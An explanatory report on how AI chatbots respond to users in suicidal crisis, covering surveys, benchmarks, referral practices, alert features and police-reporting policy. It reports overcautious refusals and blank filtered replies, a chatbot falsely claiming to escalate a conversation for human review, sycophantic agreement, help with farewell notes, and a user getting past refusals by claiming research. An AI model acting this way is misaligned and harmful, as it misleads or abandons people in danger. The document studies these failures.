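A chatbot gets far more practice than any volunteer. OpenAI can run a thousand hard conversations before each release, while a volunteer might do a few dozen role plays. But OpenAI's clinicians and software rated only the model's side of the conversation, whereas silent monitors of crisis calls also rated how the caller changed. A response can therefore satisfy every line of OpenAI's grading guide without helping the person feel better.

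Volunteers also have someone to turn to during a conversation. Crisis Text Line requires them to work with an assigned supervisor. The closest equivalent OpenAI describes is software that reroutes sensitive conversations to a safer model. The software is always available, but it can't act on warning signs it doesn't detect, and no clinician joins the conversation. It also can't consult a colleague, as a supervisor can.

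Correcting a volunteer may take one conversation about a transcript, and a good volunteer will understand the reason and apply it to other cases. To correct a model, a company has to change the model's training or instructions, then check that the change worked and broke nothing else. But the company can measure the result much more thoroughly than a crisis center can. OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its guide on suicide and self-harm became 65 percent less common, but warned that its definitions and methods keep changing, so later figures may not be comparable.

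The last safeguard is to take someone off duty. Crisis Text Line can limit a volunteer's hours, order a leave of absence or dismiss them, and other volunteers will answer the texters. NEDA could withdraw Tessa quickly because the chatbot had only one purpose, though by then NEDA had no helpline to send people back to. A company can't easily withdraw a general chatbot from conversations about suicide, because people will still start them, and a refusal may be the only answer they get. A usage limit can also cut someone off by accident. While testing an earlier model of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, Hepburn typed a message about being suicidal and needing help right away, and got a notice that the account had reached its message limit until 1 p.m.

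## People in crisis turn to general chatbots, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites 800 million weekly users, which would make about 1.2 million such people a week. The 988 Lifeline was receiving roughly 157,000 contacts a week at the time.

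This comparison is loose because ChatGPT's users live all over the world, many people who contact 988 are not suicidal, and someone who talks to ChatGPT about suicide every week is counted again each week. The estimate is also rough. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it measures them can change the number a lot, and it did not give error rates for the software that produced it. The 0.15 percent leaves out people who only hint at suicide, so the true number could be higher. Researchers still rely on the estimate, including Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026).

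### Why people choose a chatbot

Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The most common reasons for choosing it were fear that other people would judge them (33 percent), having no professional or friend to turn to at that moment (32 percent) and not wanting to burden anyone (26 percent). More than half had never tried a helpline.

Fear that a helpline would send the police was not among the main reasons people gave for turning to the chatbot. This is weak evidence that the fear doesn't matter, because only four of the 53 people said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, and the others had less reason to worry about an unwanted police visit.

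Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed a higher-risk group of 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Participants could choose more than one reason for turning to AI instead of a person.

| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
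| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

About a fifth were afraid of what telling a professional might lead to, which is the survey's closest measure of fear of dispatch. One participant said that if a hospital admitted them, nobody could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. Others may have feared losing a job or custody of a child, so the share who feared the police or a hospital is probably lower. When participants named their single most important reason, only 5.9 percent chose distrust or fear of the system.

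The survey may understate this fear among chatbot users in general, because 71 percent of its participants were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication, so most had already told a professional something. Even so, both surveys suggest that a crisis line would win back only a minority of these people by promising never to send the police. It might reach more of them by convincing them that they are not a burden.

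### How well chatbots respond

Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

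Most models too readily helped with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some did this in the same reply that urged the user to seek support. A test that only checks whether a reply includes a hotline number would therefore pass some dangerous replies.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test built at Scale AI. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each one, they also prepared a list of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of the drafted items and added many of their own. Three AI judges graded replies from 25 models. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with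 each other.

The best model met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 percent. Scores varied widely depending on what the reply was supposed to do.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
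| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Most models are good at avoiding harm but much worse at calming a crisis. They scored about the same when the danger was more urgent, averaging 70.0 percent when the user was planning suicide or self-harm and 71.9 percent when the user was already acting.

Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. DistressBench, which appeared the same month, shows this pattern too, but the failures it found were mostly milder than the headline suggests. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for getting help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5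 percent still offered some route to a human, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. If the replies that missed nothing also offered a route, then only about 2 percent of recognized crises got none at all:

0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019.

The usual failure was incomplete or generic advice, such as a hotline number when the clinician had wanted a particular service or safety step.

Another study had worse results. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* described an October 2025 study in which general chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to appropriate resources in about 25 percent of conversations. Companion chatbots, which users treat as friends or partners, did worse. The study tested older models, and the teenagers' problems included sexual assault as well as suicidal thoughts, so comparing its results with the previous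 ones doesn't show how much chatbots have improved.

DistressBench probably gives higher scores to long replies, because a longer reply has more chances to satisfy an item on its scoring list. The top-scoring model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 across all models. Someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and a crisis counselor would not send that many at once. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgment of whether a reply was good enough.

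Excessive caution is also a problem. One model in the test returned nothing in 7.5 percent of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. It returned nothing in 34.2 percent of the conversations in which a user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide. In a 2025 RAND study that Saltz and Leibowicz summarize, Gemini would not answer when asked how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT would not answer when asked for the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts.

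These tests all used simulated users, but Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed real ones. Three-quarters said AI support was often or very often helpful. Participants with recent suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others but more harm. Of those who had actively thought about killing themselves, 66.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, discouraged them from talking to people or reinforced a false belief, compared with 44.1 percent of those without active suicidal thoughts. People in more danger may get worse replies, or they may bring up harder subjects, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a company that looks only at average satisfaction could miss the problem.

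### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that their models' safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Several things probably contribute.

A model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, so after a hundred messages its safety instructions are a small part of that text. Training also pushes models toward agreement, because the people who rate replies tend to prefer agreeable ones. One agreeable reply to a hopeless remark may do little damage, but the next reply builds on it. Users can also deliberately get around safeguards. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who described getting past a chatbot's refusals during his own crisis by claiming that he was not suicidal and that his questions were for research.

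Signs of a crisis can be spread across several messages, none of them alarming alone. A user might mention losing a job, then giving away a dog, then feeling strangely calm. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit focused on children's safety, found in November 2025 that leading chatbots often missed such "breadcrumbs". Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported a similar result from the company Mpathic, which tested six major models.

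Chatbots' replies can get worse over a long conversation, but this is hard to measure. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* covers SIM-VAIL, a study that tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations of up to ten turns. Risk tended to build up over several turns rather than appear suddenly. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2 percent on single messages and 68.5 percent on longer exchanges, but nearly all of the longer exchanges had only three user messages, and they may simply have been harder. Rein and colleagues tried to find the turn at which replies got worse, but gave up because clinicians rating the same turns agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of about 0.03).

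They also had trained testers try to provoke one small Google model over about 40 exchanges. Of the 20 conversations, 18 ended with at least one violation, most often flattery or agreement that the testers judged unsafe. This shows that a determined person can get such a model to fail, but it is weak evidence of how often a model fails with someone who isn't trying to provoke it.

OpenAI's main answer so far is what it calls safety summaries, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced in May. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a separate model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about them. If the user later starts another conversation and makes a request that might look harmless on its own but could be dangerous in light of the note, ChatGPT can refuse details, try to calm the situation or suggest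 help. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for general personalization.

In OpenAI's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50 percent within long conversations, and by 39 percent across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI's announcement did not give the starting rates. A 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 60 percent safe responses to 90, or from 20 to 30, which would still leave most responses unsafe. The tests also used cases that OpenAI had designed to be difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

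The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could lead ChatGPT to respond too cautiously to a novelist for weeks, or to treat someone as safer than they are. The notes still seem worthwhile if they do expire and users can correct them, but the announcement doesn't describe a way for users to do so.

### Hotline numbers, handoffs and abandonment

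Chatbots typically give a suicidal user a hotline number, and some have then ended the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' policies as of February 2026. They describe Gemini as redirecting the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation when it classified a prompt as likely to involve suicide. Anthropic's Claude showed a banner with crisis resources, and ChatGPT offered a hotline along with techniques such as grounding exercises, which direct a person's attention to their surroundings.

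Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, call refusals and templated referrals "avoidant design" and argue that they are meant to protect companies from lawsuits. They think a cold referral can make someone opening up for the first time less willing to try again. Several of them work or worked at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and the paper suggests protecting companies from liability if they follow agreed guidelines. The argument still deserves consideration because people with no stake in that protection have reached similar conclusions.

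Saltz and Leibowicz suggest that cutting off a conversation with someone in crisis may itself harm them because it effectively abandons them. They describe a 2025 study in which four mental health professionals defined five behaviors that a good crisis response should include. Few of the six models tested consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. In another study, an open model called OLMo became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of suicide risk, which is the opposite of what a crisis counselor should do.

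There is little evidence that giving people a helpline number works. None of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported contacting a helpline after talking to the chatbot, even when it had repeatedly suggested doing so. One said they "kept getting frustrated" by the suggestion and finally went to sleep. But 60 percent used a coping skill, talked to a friend or relative, or sought professional care, all of which tend to help.

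Varadarajan and colleagues found that people whose chatbot suggested professional or crisis support were about as likely as others to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). People whose chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted, a clearer association. Neither finding establishes cause. For example, chatbots may suggest friends mainly to people who have mentioned having some. The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect of professional referrals. Showing a crisis line number takes almost no effort, and if one person in a thousand used it, that would be 1,200 people a week. A survey of 53 or even 202 people would probably include none of them.

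There is therefore still good reason for a chatbot to give a crisis line number, but little reason for it to end the conversation there. The best argument for ending it is that a chatbot whose safeguards weaken over time shouldn't keep talking to someone who might die, but a company can make the chatbot refuse to help with a dangerous request while still responding to the person. Kaveladze and colleagues propose training chatbots like community helpers, such as teachers and clergy, who learn to notice warning signs. The chatbot would ask directly about suicide, stay in the conversation, and help the user make a safety plan or practice a call to a crisis line. It would also tell the user that a trained person is more reliable.

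A warm handoff would go further by connecting the user directly to a person. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which adolescents with depression or anxiety were more likely to engage with care after a warm handoff than after an electronic referral. The mental health staff in that study worked in the same clinic as the children's doctors, whereas a chatbot would be passing someone to a stranger at a crisis center. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that connected suicidal users directly to human support.

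Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular reply acknowledged what the user said and then showed crisis resources. Participants were split on immediately connecting the user to a person, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last.

The researchers also measured each participant's preference by subtracting their average rank for the three replies that offered resources or a handoff from their average rank for the three that continued the conversation. A positive score means they preferred resources or a handoff. The score averaged 1.30 among people with no recent suicidal thoughts, 0.54 among those with some, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of serious risk. The people at greatest risk were roughly indifferent on average, which is a reason to offer a handoff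 and let the user decide.

Handoffs could also add to the load on 988. If a quarter of the 1.2 million people were in the United States and one in ten of them accepted a handoff, 988 would receive 30,000 more contacts a week, an increase of about a fifth. 988 can also send the police without the user's consent. Someone who chose a chatbot partly to avoid that ought to know before agreeing to a handoff, and the chatbot could tell them in one sentence.

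### What a detector would flag in a week

Before a company can offer a handoff, or alert a relative or the police, it has to find the people who may need one. Suppose that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million of whom show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 percent of these people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). In one week it would flag

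- 0.90 × 1.2 million = 1.08 million people who do show signs of planning
- 0.01 × 798.8 million ≈ 7.99 million people who don't

That makes about 9.1 million flags, of which only 12 percent are correct. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 756,000 hours, enough to occupy about 19,000 people for 40 hours a week without a break. The detector would still miss 120,000 people.

These error rates are invented, but OpenAI says its own detection also has to tolerate some false positives to be useful. Better specificity helps a lot, and so might having the chatbot ask flagged users whether they are thinking about suicide. The last row of the table shows the result if this question correctly identifies 90 percent of the people in danger and 95 percent of the rest.

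| Method | Weekly flags for review | Share correct | People missed | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% specificity | 9.1 million | 12% | 120,000 | 19,000 |
| 99.9% specificity | 1.9 million | 57% | 120,000 | 3,900 |
| 99% specificity, then a direct question | 1.4 million | 71% | 228,000 | 2,900 |

The weakness of asking is that people can lie. A user who fears the consequences of an honest answer has a reason to say no, and is more likely to do so if they know the chatbot calls the police. The accuracy of the answers therefore depends on what the company does with them. Crisis lines face the same problem when callers know the line may send emergency services.

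Software can also act on a flag without a reviewer. Seven or eight million unnecessary banners a week would annoy people and might teach some to ignore banners, but they would do little other harm, whereas the same number of unnecessary police visits would be catastrophic.

### Laws that require a crisis protocol

Some states now require companies to look for suicidal users. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Companies must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to make similar referrals. California defines a companion chatbot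 as AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, which could easily include a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

Referral is also the response with the least evidence that it connects people with help. A company could meet the minimum requirement by showing a crisis line number and doing nothing else, although neither law stops its chatbot from continuing the conversation.

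The California law also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't specify any. Clinicians have tested methods, such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that separates a wish to be dead from a plan and an intent to carry it out. But the scale depends on somebody asking the questions, so evidence that it works in a clinic doesn't show that software can infer the answers from a request for help with a poem. A chatbot that asked the questions would be closer to the tested method, though people may answer software differently.

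Software developers don't yet have an agreed standard to test against. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) attributes slow progress partly to the lack of good labeled examples and a shared set of crisis categories. It offers six categories and more than 2,000 user messages from 12 public sources. At a March 2026 workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz helped organize, participants from AI companies and mental health groups broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to grade themselves against their own rubrics. A common test wouldn't settle clinicians' disagreements. In the RAND study, chatbots responded consistently to questions that experts rated very high or very low in risk, but varied on those in between, where a threshold would have to be set.

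A single threshold would probably be a mistake anyway, because the right one depends on the response. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is really in danger, B the good that a response does if they are, and C the harm it does if they aren't. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

If a banner helps someone in danger 50 times as much as it bothers someone who isn't, the company should show it whenever p is above about 2 percent. If an unwanted police visit does a fifth as much harm as a needed one does good, p should be above 17 percent to justify the visit. With the detector above, a flag would justify the banner but not the visit.

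Nobody knows the real values of B and C for any of these responses, and the reporting rules will do little to reveal them. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots made in the previous year. A company with a poor detector could report millions of referrals and appear more diligent than one with a good detector. The number of people who reached a counselor after a referral would be more useful. A company and a crisis line could count this together without naming anyone.

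## Whom AI companies alert when a user is in danger, 2025 to 2026

When a chatbot gives a suicidal user the number of a crisis line, nobody else learns that the user is in danger. Two deaths in early 2025 led people to ask whether the chatbot's maker should tell someone. OpenAI has since begun alerting some parents and, for adults who opt in, a friend or relative. It also reports some users to the police, but the reason it gives is danger to other people.

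### Two deaths and what an alert might have changed

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Five months later, her family discovered that she had been confiding in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist called Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). In early November, Rottenberg wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. The chatbot urged her to contact someone immediately. She was seeing a human therapist, but told the chatbot that she had told no one else about her suicidal thoughts and did not intend to.

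Reiley asked whether the chatbot should have reported the danger to someone who could have intervened. An alert in early November would have reached Rottenberg's parents five or six weeks before she told them, in mid-December, that she was suicidal. She then persuaded them that the danger had passed. After that, a brief alert that she had mentioned suicide would have added little. Knowing that she had been planning it for weeks would have helped them more, but OpenAI could only have told them that by revealing part of the conversation.

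Reiley also recognizes why an alert might have failed. She suspects that her daughter hid the worst from her therapist for fear of being committed to a hospital. She told Hepburn in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log* that many people confide in chatbots because a chatbot lacks "the power to rat them out". WKBW, a television station in Buffalo, reported that Rottenberg had instructed ChatGPT to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals. If she had known that it could contact her parents, she might have told it nothing.

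Reiley might not regard that as a loss. In NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she said that without the chatbot, her daughter would probably have revealed more of her distress to her friend, her therapist or her parents. Nobody can tell whether Rottenberg would have done so, but the harm of scaring people away from a chatbot depends on whom they would talk to instead. An alert that deters them does little harm if they would tell a friend, but if they would tell nobody, it removes the one place where they were honest.

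Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for homework and began telling it about suicidal thoughts in December 2024, according to Fortune (2025). He mentioned suicide 213 times, and OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. His mother, Maria Raine, said of the chatbot, "It knows that he's suicidal with a plan, and it doesn't do anything," as eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported.

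The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August. Their complaint argued that the company could have stopped his conversations or flagged them for human review, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

The argument for an alert is stronger in Raine's case than in Rottenberg's, because Raine was a child and the warning signs continued for months. A single flag is usually wrong. Hundreds of flags on one account are much better evidence, but not proof, since a teenager writing a dark novel could also produce hundreds.

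A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, suggests why OpenAI could flag 377 messages and do nothing. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. Software could therefore label a message without anyone at OpenAI seeing the label.

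The Raines have asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, quarterly audits by an independent monitor and an automatic end to any conversation about self-harm, according to PPC Land. Ending these conversations automatically would be risky, because it would also cut off people whom the chatbot was helping. As of about December 1, 2026, the families' lawsuits were still before a San Francisco court, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

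### OpenAI's rule on calling the police

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued the company. It said that when software detects a user planning to harm other people, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police. The company said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement" because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private and wanted to respect users' privacy.

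Privacy can't fully explain this rule. OpenAI's staff read conversations about killing a neighbor and sometimes report them, even though those are as private as conversations about suicide. The company must also believe that danger to someone else justifies a breach of privacy that danger to oneself doesn't. Samaritans make a similar distinction, but the 988 Lifeline doesn't.

OpenAI could have justified its caution better, without relying on privacy. The main objections to crisis lines sending emergency services without a caller's consent also apply to OpenAI, and the company can't question a user before deciding, as a counselor can.

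The rule still seems to apply to adults. OpenAI left room for a change by calling the rule current, but its main new protection for suicidal adults alerts a friend instead of the police. The police can still ask OpenAI for information. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) may answer a government request without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone, possibly the user, is in danger of death or serious injury. For example, officers searching for a missing man who had left a suicide note might ask for his account details. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 28 emergency requests between January and June 2026. Such requests depend on somebody already being worried, so the policy doesn't help a user who has told only the chatbot.

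In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a different rule for minors, under which the company might call the authorities if a young user was seriously suicidal and it could not reach the parents. This would be nonconsensual dispatch, decided by company reviewers instead of a crisis counselor. It is easier to defend for a 14-year-old than for an adult, because adults already make many decisions for children, but a police visit is no safer for a child.

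### Alerts to parents

The first alerts went to parents. OpenAI said in October 2025 that parents can't read a teenager's conversations by default, but that it may notify them if its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The alerts work only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts.

In Raine's case, such an alert could have reached his parents up to four months before he died, if they had linked their accounts and he had kept using his. A determined teenager can open another account, but many teenagers will not bother, especially early on, when they are asking about homework and have no reason to hide.

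Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This extends the stricter content rules to teenagers whose parents have done nothing. It doesn't by itself extend the alerts to them, because OpenAI can know a user's age without having a way to reach a parent. Under Altman's rule, OpenAI would call the authorities about these teenagers instead.

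Age estimates also make that rule more dangerous. If the software mistakes a 25-year-old for a teenager, OpenAI will find no parent to call and might send the police to an adult it would otherwise have left alone. Adults can correct the mistake by proving their age, but someone in crisis is unlikely to do so. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October 2026 announcement gave no figures on how often the estimates are wrong.

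A parent is often the best person to alert, because parents can sit with a child all night, make the home safer and find a doctor. But some teenagers are suicidal because of what happens at home, and the teenager doesn't choose who gets the alert. A reviewer who has read the conversation may know that a father is the cause. Alerting a different adult would then be sensible, but OpenAI may not know of one. In August 2025, the company said it was exploring a way for teenagers to name an emergency contact, with parental oversight. This could solve the problem if parents couldn't veto the choice.

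Common Sense Media tested the teen version of ChatGPT extensively and judged it an unacceptable risk, finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That verdict is on the product as a whole, and a chatbot can give a teenager bad replies but still alert the parents promptly, or give good replies but fail to alert them promptly. Testers could check the alerts directly by linking a parent's and a teenager's account, simulating conversations at several levels of danger, and recording how often and how quickly alerts arrived.

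### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI extended alerts to adults on May 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The feature is optional. The announcement and the help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe the following steps:

1. The user nominates one adult in ChatGPT's settings. An email address is required and a phone number recommended.
2. That person receives an invitation and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can pick someone else.
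3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious danger.
4. If the software finds it, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
5. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI tries to complete this step in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious danger, the contact gets a brief message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. OpenAI does not send them any of the conversation.

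The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI promises that nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact unless the user sees the warning.

The warning is the best part of the design. It gives the user a chance to call the friend first, which may go better than having the friend learn about it from a company. It also avoids the deception that critics see in crisis lines that promise confidentiality and then send the police. But it gives a user who doesn't want help time to prevent it, presumably by removing the contact before the reviewers finish or by ignoring the friend's call.

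Trusted Contact is more like a psychiatric advance directive than like dispatching emergency services, because the person decides beforehand what should happen in a crisis.

| | Advance directive | Trusted Contact | Nonconsensual dispatch by 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person agrees | Before the crisis | Before the crisis | Never |
| Who judges the danger | Clinicians who see the person | Software, then a reviewer who reads the conversation | A counselor who is talking with the person |
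| Who responds | Clinicians | A friend or relative | Police or other emergency responders |
| How the person can stop it | Varies with the law and their state of mind | By removing the contact | By agreeing to a safer step |

Agreeing to an alert in advance answers part of the old argument about narrowed thinking. If someone chose a contact in March, when they were well, and objects to the alert in June, the earlier choice is some evidence of what they want when they can think clearly.

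An advance directive can go further, because some people write one so that others will overrule them later. Trusted Contact can't work this way while users can cancel it freely. OpenAI could offer a stronger version in which removing the contact took, say, 48 hours. Some users who know how their crises develop would probably choose it, though the delay would be dangerous if the contact had become abusive.

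An advance directive can also specify what should happen, such as which hospital to use or avoid. A Trusted Contact user agrees only that a friend will hear about the danger, and the friend may then do something the user would never have accepted. In its sample message, OpenAI tells contacts to call emergency services or a crisis line if they fear for the person's immediate safety. A friend in another city who knows only that suicide came up in a worrying way may well call 911. Police would then arrive at the home of someone who had not agreed to that, sent by a person who knew less than a 988 counselor would. Users should discuss this with their contact beforehand, as OpenAI recommends.

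### Where the alerts fall short

Alerts can only protect people who have set them up. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but shared no numbers. In September, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported that the feature was hard to find and that someone in crisis might struggle to set it up. OpenAI could easily help by offering Trusted Contact during ordinary use, or after a user first mentions feeling low, when they may still be able to consider whom to choose.

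Better placement would not reach everyone. People who would nominate a friend are probably more willing than average to tell that friend they are suicidal. Rottenberg, who told the chatbot to keep everything private, seems very unlikely to have signed up, so an optional alert would not help a user like her. Making the alert compulsory might drive such a user away.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, called the feature a small step in the right direction. She told NPR that users can get around it with a second account, and that someone who is already struggling could be hurt if a friend doesn't accept the invitation. She would rather see companies work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation. OpenAI treats crisis lines as separate organizations and takes no part in users' conversations with them, so the chatbot can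 provide a phone number, but the user has to start again with a stranger.

Trusted Contact is also slow. An hour's delay is reasonable when a friend plans to check in that evening, but far too long when the user has already begun a suicide attempt, and the friend may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI acknowledges that the feature is not an emergency service. It is better suited to someone at risk over several weeks than to someone in immediate danger.

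Even the hour may be optimistic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. Suppose that 1 percent of users had an active contact and OpenAI used the detector from the earlier example, which flagged 9.1 million people a week. Reviewing the resulting 91,000 or so weekly flags at five minutes each would take roughly 190 full-time people, with some on duty at all hours. A stricter detector would reduce the load but miss more users in danger.

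One problem with the warning to users is that ChatGPT has made false promises about human review. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a man who had become delusional while using it in May 2025. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and that his distress had triggered an internal flag.

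The same falsehood could be fatal in a suicidal crisis, because a user who believes that a human is reading the conversation might wait for help that isn't coming. Real warnings therefore need to look different from anything the model can write, and OpenAI needs to test whether the model invents such warnings. Users should also be able to check in the settings whether a review is under way.

### Tumbler Ridge and the looser police criteria

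A major dispute over reporting users began with a threat to other people. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of someone who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that this was because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

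According to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?*, some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian authorities at the time, but management declined. The shooter also opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the shooter's name.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a means and a time to report someone, because a user close to violence may never discuss all three with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with hard cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its software's thresholds.

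In her letter of February 26, about two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with the experts on its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in place before the attack, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones. Either nobody did so or the recheck missed this account, and O'Leary did not say which. A company that changes its threshold should probably review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, which are few enough for people to read.

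The case of the account that OpenAI didn't report, whose owner then killed people, is also limited evidence of how readily companies should report users. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts it left unreported whose owners hurt no one. If there were 20, reporting all 21 would seem worthwhile, but if there were 20,000, the police might not have been able to pick out the right one even with OpenAI's report.

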